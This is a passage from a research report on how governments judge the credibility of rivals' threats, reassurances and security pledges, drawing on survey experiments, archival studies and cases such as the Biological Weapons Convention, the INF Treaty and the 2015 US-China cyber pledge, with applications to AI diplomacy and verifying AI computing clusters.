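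In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested how people in a threatened country interpret the threat. In October 2025, 1,404 Americans read about a foreign country that wanted the United States to leave a military base in a neighbouring state. If the country made a threat, respondents were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to expect an attack. If it made a threat and then did nothing, they were 29 points less likely to think that its people approved of their leader's handling of the dispute.

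These effects were about the same whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship, which counts against the idea that only elected governments can bind themselves with public statements. If the result applied to AI, American listeners would find a public commitment by the Chinese government as credible as one by an elected government, other things being equal. But the experiment does not prove that respondents believed the threat because of audience costs. They may have reasoned that a country that threatens an attack is more likely to be planning one.

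The punishment for breaking a promise of restraint is more relevant to AI diplomacy, and experiments on it have produced conflicting results. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* tested whether Americans would disapprove of a president who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. According to Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, they did, and Quek later found something similar, but a 2023 replication by Takei and Paolino failed. Even the positive results concern a promise that keeps the voters' own soldiers out of a war, so they do little to settle Patell and Guest's doubts about promises made to a foreign adversary.

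### Reassurance from a rival

In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested whether people believe a rival that claims to be peaceful. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public, using the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

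Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's outlook and dismiss evidence that does not. But some of the polarisation over Iran could have arisen without bias if the most suspicious respondents began with very little trust. In the example at the start of this report, a data centre inspection raised one observer's confidence from 30% to 72% and another's from 5% to 24%. The gap between them grew from 25 to 48 percentage points, even though both treated the evidence in the same way.

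The officials who can block an agreement may be the hardest to persuade with a concession. An offer that gives up enough to impress a sympathetic diplomat may do little to change a suspicious defence official's view.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested whether a rival's military power and past conduct affect belief in its assurances. In March 2018, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the disputed Diaoyu or Senkaku Islands, threatened consequences if Washington refused, and said that it looked forward to peaceful relations. Versions of the story differed in which of the two countries was the stronger military power in the region, and in whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

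A good record made China's assurance slightly more believable. On a scale from 0 to 4, average confidence that China would leave American forces alone if it got the islands rose from 1.72 to 2.06. Respondents were also about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority reduced belief in the assurance by about 0.2 points and increased belief in the threat by about 0.45.

The second finding supports one of the main worries about a government that is ahead in AI, which is that as it becomes more powerful, other countries take its threats more seriously and its promises of restraint less seriously. In this experiment, a good record more than made up for the loss of trust, but the only advantage respondents considered was military superiority in one region, which is far less than the dominance rivals might fear from advanced AI.

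The design also has no neutral case in which respondents read nothing about China's past conduct, so the difference of a third of a point could reflect a reward for keeping the agreement, a penalty for breaking it, or both. People tend to give bad news more weight than good, which psychologists call negativity bias. If respondents did so here, most of the difference may have been a penalty, and a rival that behaved well would gain less than these figures suggest.

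Takei comes closer to isolating the penalty. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This information reduced the share who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance, although a finer four-point scale showed a small but clear drop.

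American respondents thus judged much the same behaviour more harshly in a rival than in an ally. This gives a rival more reason to keep its public pledges, but it also suggests that Americans might overlook broken AI commitments by friendly countries. Chinese respondents might well show the same bias in reverse, but the experiment included only Americans. Respondents were still willing to cooperate with a country on shared concerns when they doubted its word on other matters. Mistrust over Taiwan, for example, need not rule out an agreement on AI accidents.

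### Why free words did better than costly reassurance

Cheap talk influenced people more than simple theory predicts, while costly or well-supported reassurance influenced them less than a government might hope. The experiments measured different things, so the comparison is not exact, but Tingley and Walter's results suggest a plausible reason for the difference. The students who responded most to cheap talk were dealing with anonymous partners and had little other information. The Americans who read about Iran or China already had opinions of those countries, and they weighed one more piece of good news against everything else they believed.

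If that explanation is right, cheap talk about AI safety should matter most on subjects where the two governments have not formed firm expectations of each other. An early message about how to handle a runaway AI system might have more effect than another general assurance of peaceful intent. None of these experiments used an AI scenario, so this remains a guess.

People also differ in how they read signals. Solimena's *Can a Leopard Change Its Spots?* reports a survey experiment with more than 1,700 people in several countries. It found only partial support for the theory of costly signalling, and respondents varied in how they explained a state's behaviour. The same concession could therefore reassure one foreign official but not another, and the government making it might not know which official has more influence.

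### From students and voters to governments

In Charness's game with Aumann's payoffs, a player who wrongly trusted a partner lost about 47 cents in that round. A government that wrongly trusted a rival's pause in AI development might lose its independence, so it would probably demand much stronger evidence. Governments also have intelligence agencies, legal advisers and officials who look for ways a promise might be a trick. Charness suggests that for sophisticated players it might not matter whether the sender chose before or after making the promise.

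Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that political elites tend to be more patient than the public and better at thinking several steps ahead. They expect the effects in their experiment to differ in size among elites but not in direction, and they found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Takei and colleagues describe a study of how people judge a state's resolve, in which results from the American public largely held among members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. This finding is encouraging for research on threats, but it does not show how these politicians would respond to reassurance from an enemy.

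Survey experiments also make the receiver's job much easier than it is in practice. Quek told respondents what Country X had paid, and Cebul and colleagues told them whether China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, so respondents never had to ask whether the payment was real or a breach had been hidden. A government watching a rival's AI programme would have to establish such facts itself, often while professionals tried to deceive it. The modest effects of reassurance in these surveys are therefore probably close to a best case.

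## What archives show about how governments read each other

Officials who had to interpret a rival's words during disputes left memoranda, cables and meeting minutes. Historians use these papers to reconstruct individual decisions, and political scientists have searched thousands of them at a time for the statements and acts that changed officials' minds.

### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis's distinction between signals and indices, from *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), helps sort this evidence. As Trager (2016) explains in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, signals are statements that a government can manipulate to give a particular impression, and indices are things it cannot manipulate, such as its population or resources. Something works as an index only if the observer believes it reflects the sender's real character or abilities. A minister's speech about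 AI safety is a signal, whereas the number of advanced chips a country owns is an index of what it could build.

This differs from the distinction between cheap talk and costly signals. An insincere government can send a costly signal if it accepts the sacrifice involved, and an index may require no sacrifice. For example, if an official mentions on a tapped telephone that a project has stopped, the remark is an index as long as the official doesn't know anyone is listening.

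Once a government learns which indices its rival trusts, it has a reason to fake them. If American analysts judged Chinese restraint by activity at known data centres, a Chinese government that meant to race could move its work to other sites. An American government could mislead Chinese analysts in the same way.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that American, British and French troops leave West Berlin. The crisis continued on and off until 1963, and the White House had to judge how far the Soviet Union would go. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents from those years, covering public and private Soviet statements and the White House's own evaluations of Soviet resolve. They could therefore measure American beliefs from what officials wrote at the time,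 instead of inferring them from what America did next. They processed the texts with statistical learning, in which a program finds patterns in a large body of data, and compared the evaluations with what the Soviets had said and done.

Material actions influenced the White House more than public or private statements did. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, which were noisier. Katagiri and Min attribute this to the volume of information that policymakers receive. Governments say so much in public, to so many audiences, that officials struggle to pick out the few meaningful remarks, whereas private messages reach them through a more precise channel.

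This ranking seems to conflict with the theory of audience costs, which predicts that public threats are more credible than private ones. But governments choose what to say privately, and Soviet leaders may have reserved private messages for serious matters. If so, those messages were more persuasive partly because of their content, and a government would gain little by moving its stock phrases from speeches into private letters.

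The study also measures beliefs about resolve, which is easier to show through actions than restraint is. Tanks moving towards a border are visible evidence that a state may fight. Evidence of restraint in AI would often be something that didn't happen, such as a large training run that a company never started.

### Sixty years of British inferences

In *Diplomacy* (2017), Trager studied a much longer period. He collected the conclusions that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security plans of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia. His source was the Confidential Print, the papers that the British Foreign Office circulated to the cabinet, its own officials and the monarch. From the 1850s, these included nearly every important Foreign Office document, according to *How Perceptions of Intentions Form* (Trager 2017).

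*The Inference Dataset* (2017), an appendix to the book, explains how Trager counted inferences. Each pairing of a cause with a conclusion is one observation, so if a speech and a treaty both led an official to think Germany was hostile, he counted two. If officials drew the same inference several times, he counted it once and noted the repetitions separately.

About half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters. Military factors, such as weapons programmes and calculations of relative power, accounted for a much smaller share. This finding and the Berlin study's can both be right because they measure different things. In an invented example, officials learn of 1,000 conversations and 60 military moves, and draw 50 inferences from the conversations and 30 from the moves. Diplomacy is the larger source, but each military move produces, on average, ten times as many inferences as each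 conversation. Trager's figure shows that British officials learned a lot from talk overall, but it doesn't show that they learned much from a typical statement.

Some of the most informative statements were refusals. In 1859 the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia, which hoped to unify Italy, held manoeuvres near the Austrian border, and Austria mobilised. Other powers proposed that Austria pull back its troops if Piedmont demobilised. Austria privately insisted that Piedmont demobilise first, and the British ambassador concluded that he had "not the smallest hope" of a compromise. *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter of Trager's book, argues that Austria showed its resolve by passing up an easier compromise, as the United States did when it gave Iraq a seven-day deadline in 1991. That reasoning is Trager's reconstruction, and he acknowledges that other factors affected the ambassador's view.

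The British also learned from other states' approaches to each other. A state that offers a potential ally unusually good terms may be preparing for a conflict with someone else. Trager uses this to explain why British officials came to see Germany as more hostile to France and Russia. A government that offered third countries AI chips on generous terms might alarm its rival in the same way, whatever it told that rival about cooperation.

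Weaker states conveyed more information through their threats than stronger states did. This fits one of Trager's models, in which a weaker state runs a greater risk by making a threat. A listener should therefore learn more from an open refusal to cooperate on AI when it comes from the government that is behind.

The lessons officials drew from diplomacy could last for decades. During the Crimean War in the 1850s, Austria threatened Russia, which had considered it a close ally. According to *Diplomacy* (2017), the rivalry that helped destroy both imperial houses might never have begun if the young emperor Franz Joseph had taken Prince Metternich's advice to stay neutral. Nobody can test that claim, but it suggests that a government's harsh words about a rival may still affect relations after the dispute that produced them has ended.

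### Leaders and intelligence services

Members of the same government can also read an adversary differently. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares three accounts of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they watch for revealing behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation. The second is that they look at military capabilities. The third, Yarhi-Milo's own selective attention thesis, is that different people in the same government attend to different evidence.

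She argues that political leaders interpret a rival through their own theories, expectations and needs. They sometimes ignore costly signals and focus more on information that is less costly but more vivid, meaning personal and emotionally involving. Intelligence services typically concentrate on the adversary's military inventory. In his second term, for example, Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after meeting him, while American intelligence agencies continued to focus their estimates on Soviet forces.

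An abstract for a talk at Harvard's Belfer Center reports much the same division in American assessments of Soviet intentions. Intelligence estimates relied on Soviet capabilities, while decision-makers gave them very little weight. In the abstract's account, however, Soviet behaviour shaped decision-makers' views more than vivid impressions did. The two are difficult to separate, since an event such as the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan was both costly and vivid.

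If governments read each other's AI programmes in this way, a frank conversation between presidents might change their minds without persuading their intelligence services. Those services would keep counting chips and data centres, which show a country's ability to race but little about its intentions. A chip register might interest the services more, but a leader who had already decided the other side was dishonest might barely notice it.

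A leader can make a dramatic and politically damaging gesture and still fail to convince the other side. In *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of Trager's book, Marcus Holmes recalls the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's visit to Israel in 1977. Sadat's foreign minister resigned over it, yet Israeli defence officials worried that it was a trick, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, was not convinced of Sadat's peaceful intent. Egypt's expulsion from the Arab League and Sadat's assassination are often counted among the visit's consequences too, but they came later, so Israeli officials in 1977 could only guess at much of the damage that would follow.

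### Bluffers, voters and the record of past threats

In the roundtable by Maddux and colleagues, Sartori notes that most statistical research on credibility examines what states did, typically whether the target of a threat backed down, because scholars have considered the beliefs of historical figures too hard to measure. She tested her own theory of reputation this way in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005). Using records of past military disputes, she found that states recently caught bluffing were less successful at deterring opponents.

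The result supports the theory, but it is uncertain which threats were bluffs. Dispute records can show that a state made a threat and then gave way, but not whether it ever meant to fight. A state that gives way may also simply be weak, and opponents would defy a weak state again whatever they thought of its honesty. The reputation may also belong to individual diplomats rather than to the state. The British diplomat Harold Nicolson, whom Trager quotes, described a "Stock Market of diplomatic reputation" in which professional diplomats rated one another. If so, a new envoy on AI would not inherit a predecessor's reputation for honesty, good or bad.

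Other research suggests that words matter less. Trager reports that Huth and Russett (1984) and Danilovic (2002) attribute successful deterrence to the defending state's power and its interest in the ally it is protecting, rather than to the signals it sends. An analyst applying this to AI would focus less on a government's safety speeches and more on what it stood to gain from racing.

The dispute over audience costs also depends on how scholars read past crises. Snyder and Borghard looked for such costs in crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders think it unwise to make unambiguous commitments, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said. They also argue that voters want their country to look resolute even if nobody has made a threat, and they doubt that authoritarian governments read democratic politics as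 the theory assumes. Trager notes that real leaders often hedge, although Fearon's theory implies that those willing to fight should make their threats as explicit as possible.

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser examined the related idea that democracies make more credible threats because voters can punish their leaders. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), they argued that the datasets used to support this idea contained few actual threats and measured success badly. In a dataset designed for the question, threats from democracies worked no more often than threats from other states.

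Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs should be hard to observe if they work. A leader who expects to be punished for backing down will either avoid making the threat or carry it out, so the leaders who do back down will mostly be those who faced a small penalty. Kurizaki and Whang tried to correct for this in 2015 with a statistical model of the choices each side faces in a crisis. According to Trager, they found that audience costs exist, are higher when the threatening state is more democratic, and affect crises as the theory predicts. Their estimates depend on whether the model describes leaders' choices correctly, which is harder to check than a count of threats that worked.

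Downes and Sechser's result could also be right without refuting the theory. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs too, in which case democracies might have no visible advantage. Jessica Weiss added in 2013 that an autocracy raises the stakes for itself when it tolerates popular protests over a dispute, so allowing them is part of the signal. This might help a Chinese leader make a threat credible, but people in Beijing or Washington are unlikely to protest for restraint towards a rival in AI.

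McManus, in *Statements of Resolve*, emphasises a different condition, the leader's ability to follow through. This probably matters for promises as well as threats. A president who offers to pause AI development may be sincere, but a foreign government has reason to discount the offer if Congress, the courts or the companies could block the pause.

### What the papers leave out

Sartori warns that officials write memoranda to win support for a policy and make their department look good, as well as to record their beliefs. They also may not know exactly why they reached a conclusion. Foreign ministries write more about diplomacy, and armed forces write more about military matters, so Trager's finding that half of British inferences came from diplomatic encounters may partly reflect his choice of a foreign ministry's papers.

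Todd Hall, another reviewer, adds that archives cannot show which signals officials overlooked, since nobody wrote them down. Declassification leaves further gaps because governments are particularly reluctant to release intelligence sources. Intercepted messages may therefore have influenced the White House over Berlin more than the available papers show.

Researchers also favour crises, which produce dramatic decisions and large collections of documents. Trager's data include the quieter years, and he found that British officials drew inferences in similar ways during crises and outside them. But Holmes points out that most of Trager's cases concern what a state would do within days, weeks or sometimes months. A promise to restrain AI would have to hold for years, long enough for the type shift problem to matter.

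The diplomats of Trager's period also shared rules and expectations about how to deal with one another. Hall notes that the Bolsheviks did not share these at first. American and Chinese officials may not yet share them on AI, where even the meaning of "control" is unsettled.

These studies also do not measure whether the officials were right. A government that fooled the White House over Berlin would appear in Katagiri and Min's data as one whose messages had a large effect. Zhou Enlai's warning over Korea in 1950 was true, but a researcher who searched American files for evidence that officials had changed their minds would have to count it as a failure.

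## Past security pledges and what became of them

It usually takes years to find out whether a government was right to believe a rival, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. Enough evidence has now come out about some older pledges to attempt a judgement. The table compares seven of these pledges, made by the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

| Pledge | Cost when made | What outsiders could check | What later evidence showed |
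|---|---|---|---|
| United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | An arsenal that Nixon valued little | Changes at known sites, but not the absence of secret ones | Largely kept, though the CIA held back some toxin |
| Soviet Union signs the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Broken from the start, on a huge scale |
| Soviet Union halts nuclear tests, 1985 | Small at first, then growing | Most explosions, by seismograph | Kept for almost 19 months, then openly ended |
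| Both superpowers sign the INF missile treaty, 1987 | 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles | Declared sites, by inspection | Missiles destroyed by 1991; dispute over Russian compliance from 2014 |
| United States and China renounce commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Little for America, possibly more for China | Only the intrusions that somebody detected | Fewer detected intrusions, but the fall began before the pledge |
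| Xi says China does not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, 2015 | Nothing | Construction, by satellite | Guns by 2016, missiles and fighter jets by 2022 |
| China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, 1964 | Little, beyond limits on its own war plans | Some of its forces, none of its plans | Never put to the test |

### Germ weapons, given up and kept

In a White House statement on 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, renouncing lethal agents and every other method of biological warfare without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

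Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a real but probably small sacrifice. Power (2003) writes in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* that Nixon privately saw little military use in them. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the administration also expected the announcement to help it win Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Renouncing unwanted weapons reveals little about whether a government would give up weapons it values.

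Soviet analysts could watch the US Army destroy its germ weapons stockpile between 1971 and 1973 and hand over part of its main germ laboratory, Fort Detrick, to cancer research. They could not read the secret review that preceded the decision, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), which set out the options and the arguments for and against each. They also could not rule out a hidden laboratory. Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, still allowed research into offensive aspects of germ agents where defence required it, and such work is hard to tell from a weapons programme from outside. Nixon's promise was apparently sincere, but in 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite his orders.

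The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible until investigators traced the deaths to the plant in the early 1990s. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

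A careful American official in 1972 could not have known all this, but could have seen that the signature was nearly worthless as evidence of an intent to comply. Signing required no sacrifice, nobody would check compliance, and a government that planned to cheat had as much reason to sign as one that planned to comply.

It is less clear why the Soviet Union cheated. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing American germ programme. If he was right, one part of the American government was undermining a true statement by another. But Soviet military and scientific officials wanted the budgets that came with the Soviet programme, and that may have been reason enough.

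### Tests and missiles

Mikhail Gorbachev announced in July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused, arguing partly that the Soviet Union had just finished a burst of tests and could pause without losing much. Officials also remembered an earlier moratorium, which the Soviet Union had abandoned in 1961 with a series of very large explosions.

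The objection was reasonable in August 1985 but weaker a year later. A country gives up little in the first few months of a pause that follows a burst of testing, but Gorbachev kept extending the pause while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. In 1986 he also let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after saying that it would. This broke no promise, because the offer had always depended on American participation, but it showed that the pause was not a permanent change of policy.

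*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how doubts about seismic detection helped to defeat a complete test ban in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a seismologist's estimate. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

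The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. Inspectors visited declared bases and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. The treaty involved the kind of risk that Kydd's theory of reassurance calls for, but the risk was limited because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

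Historians disagree about why Gorbachev accepted these terms. Some emphasise the pressure of Reagan's arms build-up and a failing economy, and others Gorbachev's belief that security had to be mutual. The reason mattered for predicting Soviet policy, because a government that makes a concession out of weakness may withdraw it after recovering. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. By then a different government ruled in Moscow, which is consistent with the type shift problem.

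While American inspectors were counting Soviet missiles under the INF Treaty, Biopreparat was still working on germ weapons in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. An observer who judged Moscow's general sincerity from its compliance with the INF Treaty, or from the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, would have mispredicted its behaviour under the other agreement. The obvious difference is that only the INF Treaty provided for inspections, but the military may also have valued the weapons differently, and Gorbachev may have had less control over the germ programme.

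In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. The agreement contained no statement about either side's intentions, so neither had to judge whether the other was sincere. Either could have used the line to lie, but a receiver only had to believe that a message came from the other leadership, and operators could test the line every day. A channel for reporting AI incidents would have the same advantage.

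### The cyber pledge and the falling numbers

At a news conference in Washington on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced the hacking of companies for commercial gain. The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama saying that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. Xi's version, given through an interpreter, was broader because it left out the condition about commercial advantage. Obama added that the question now was whether actions would follow the words.

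The promise required the United States to give up little. American intelligence agencies already had a policy against spying for the benefit of American companies, which Obama had codified in 2014. ChinaTechNews' *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) points out that this suited a country that led in many technologies and had more to lose than to gain from commercial spying. What China gave up was harder to judge, because Xi maintained that it did not steal. Mattis (2015), in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*, replied that if this were true, a promise not to steal meant nothing.

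Unlike most commentators on such pledges, Mattis wrote down in advance what would count as evidence. Twelve days after the announcement, he argued that if Xi was sincere, Chinese cyber espionage should fall dramatically within weeks, since the People's Liberation Army (PLA) obeys the party and would be the first to cut back. If it did not fall, Xi had probably never meant to comply. Mattis also noticed that the PLA was missing from the joint body for handling complaints. The Chinese police and intelligence officials on that body had no authority to enter a military compound.

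In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. A Washington Post summary quoted by China Digital Times (2016) describes a fall from more than 60 intrusions in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

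But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. That also undermines Mattis's test, because by October 2015 the numbers had fallen a long way and even a sincere government would have had much less left to cut. FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit and suggested that Beijing might have arranged the dip to avoid bad publicity.

Several explanations fit an early decline better than the pledge does:

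- **American pressure.** In February 2013 a predecessor of FireEye's report had exposed a PLA hacking unit, and in May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, just before the numbers turned. Reports that Obama was preparing sanctions came later, in the weeks before the summit, so they may explain why Xi agreed to the pledge but not why intrusions first fell.
- **Xi's own reforms.** Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. His main reorganisation of military cyber forces came only in December 2015, too late to have started the decline, but the anti-corruption campaign began early enough.
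- **Both at once.** A writer in Lawfare suggests that American accusations helped Xi by giving him information about hackers he wanted to bring under control.
- **A smaller change than it seemed.** MIT Technology Review reports doubts about whether purely commercial spying had ever been a priority for China's central government.

FireEye itself called the agreement one point among changes that had been under way for years. Its data cannot separate the causes. More basically, FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so a move to stealthier methods would have looked like restraint. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* reports such a move, describing hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, as active but more careful than earlier groups. The first part of the same article dates the sharper targeting to late 2015 and argues that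 American pressure did influence Beijing. Break-ins may have become both rarer and better hidden.

The pledge's wording also made violations hard to identify, because it covered only theft meant to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. In the nine months after the pledge, FireEye found 13 groups breaking into corporate networks. Some were seeking navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so whether those intrusions broke the pledge depended on what someone in China later did with the files.

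Opinion of the 2015 U.S.-China cyber espionage deal changed slowly. A year after the summit, Segal found in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the issue had become much less contentious. As the trade war escalated, the cyber policy specialist James Lewis still said in Inside Cybersecurity's *CSIS' Lewis* that most people thought the deal was holding. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged Chinese hackers and said their alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment. The accusation came from the United States, the other party to the pledge, and no court has tested it at trial.

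By 2026 the dispute had reached AI. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in June said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Latin Times' *Trump Acknowledges U.S. Cyber Operations Against China* reports that in April a White House adviser had accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The 2015 wording does not clearly cover distillation, because the copier queries a model instead of breaking into a network, and the pledge applies only if a government takes part or knowingly helps.

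Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt American restraint, which was most believable when America was ahead and had little to steal. In May 2026 President Donald Trump said of cyber attacks, "what they do, we do too". He was not admitting to commercial theft, but ChinaTechNews has since argued that the old reasons for America's ban on such theft no longer hold.

### "Does not intend"

At the same press conference, Xi discussed the construction on China's artificial islands in the Spratlys, a disputed group in the South China Sea, and said that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". Americans generally called this a pledge, but Xi had stated only a present intention and had not defined "militarization".

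A careful listener already had reason to expect weapons. In April and June 2015, Chinese officials had said that the construction would serve "necessary military defense", and The Diplomat (2016) notes that airstrips were plainly part of the work before Xi spoke. A few weeks after he spoke, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson denied that China was militarising the islands but confirmed that it would build military facilities there (The Diplomat, *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea*, 2015).

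In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of an American think tank, published satellite images of the islands in which it identified large anti-aircraft guns and what were probably short-range missile-defence systems. Its director told Reuters, in remarks carried by DW, "This is militarization." The Diplomat's *New Weapons on China's Artificial Islands Don't Violate 'Non-Militarization'* (2016) disagreed, arguing that China had always exempted defensive weapons and that these guns could hit only targets that came very close. It treated long-range missiles as a different case, but China had not put any there.

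That defence was reasonable in 2016, but it did not last. In March 2022 the American commander in the region said that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands with anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, jamming equipment and fighter jets (Gomez and Favila 2022, *China fully militarized isles, Indo-Pacific commander says*). AMTI later found that China had built new sites for electronic warfare and fortified positions for mobile weapons from 2023 onwards. China could still argue that Xi had stated only an intention, and that intentions change. Its officials had also long blamed American naval patrols for militarising the area. APARC's *What Are China's Leaders Saying About the South China Sea?* nonetheless counts the episode towards a reputation for dishonesty that should lead listeners to discount Xi's cooperative statements.

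Satellite images showed that China was arming these islands, although covers hid some of the weapons. The images did not settle whether Xi had broken his word, because the two governments had never agreed on what would count as a breach. A promise to keep AI "under control" would have the same problem.

Xi made his statements on hacking and the islands on the same day, so his character alone can't explain why one looked better than the other a year later. Obama had prepared sanctions over hacking, and the two sides set up a body to hear complaints. On the islands, Obama said in his opening remarks that he had raised concerns about militarisation, encouraged the claimants to settle their disputes and insisted that American ships and aircraft would keep operating wherever international law allowed, but he threatened no penalty. This fits the idea that penalties matter more than words, but China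 may have cared more about the islands than about stolen trade secrets, and hacking had begun to fall before the pledge.

### A promise that nobody has tested

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has kept the promise so far, but this is only weak evidence that the promise is sincere. No country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, including those that refuse to make such a promise. If an insincere government would have had a 5% chance of striking first in the sixty years since 1964, and a sincere one no chance, then the absence of a first strike favours sincerity by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

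Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how adversaries reacted to pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India not to use nuclear weapons first. Adversaries believed the pledges only if political relations were already fairly good, or if the pledging state's forces were incapable of striking first. Talmadge writes in a summary of the argument that these conditions have nothing to do with whether a state has made a pledge, so the pledges themselves did little to persuade adversaries.

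The Soviet case justifies the suspicion. Moscow declared a no-first-use policy in 1982, but according to Gural's *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*, its military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine. Russia openly dropped the policy in 1993. China's conduct is better evidence than its words, because for decades it kept a small arsenal and is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack difficult. As that arsenal grows and becomes readier to fire, Talmadge's second condition gets harder to meet, even if China's intentions have not changed.

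### Which pledges people remember

These seven pledges are well known because something dramatic happened to most of them, so they can't show how often governments keep their word. Suppose governments made 100 pledges, kept 70 and broke 30. If half of the breaches were discovered and became notorious, while only one kept pledge in ten became famous, people would remember 22 pledges, of which 15, or 68%, were broken. A researcher who tracked down all 100 would instead underestimate the rate of breaches, because the 15 undiscovered ones would look like kept promises. The rate would appear to be 15%, half the true figure.

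The record of past pledges can miss violations and overlook successes. If an accident and a defector had not exposed the Soviet weapons programme, the Soviet Union's 1972 signature of the Biological Weapons Convention might still be counted as a success. Few people outside the two navies remember the Incidents at Sea agreement of the same year, which helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. Mattis's list of past promises between Washington and Beijing includes America's 1982 commitment to reduce arms sales to Taiwan and China's commitments in the 1990s to protect intellectual property. The list supports his point that both sides have real grievances, but he chose promises he thinks were broken, so it can't be used to estimate how often the two countries break their promises.

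Pledges that governments quietly drop are the hardest to find. If an official stops repeating a promise and nobody asks about it, there may be no record of when it ended.

### How easily an AI breach could hide

Cases like these are more useful for asking how a breach would be detected. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy. Daley applies their comparison to AI and places the big computing clusters that train AI models somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn a company's secrets. Computing clusters are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great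 deal of power, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an army on the same day.

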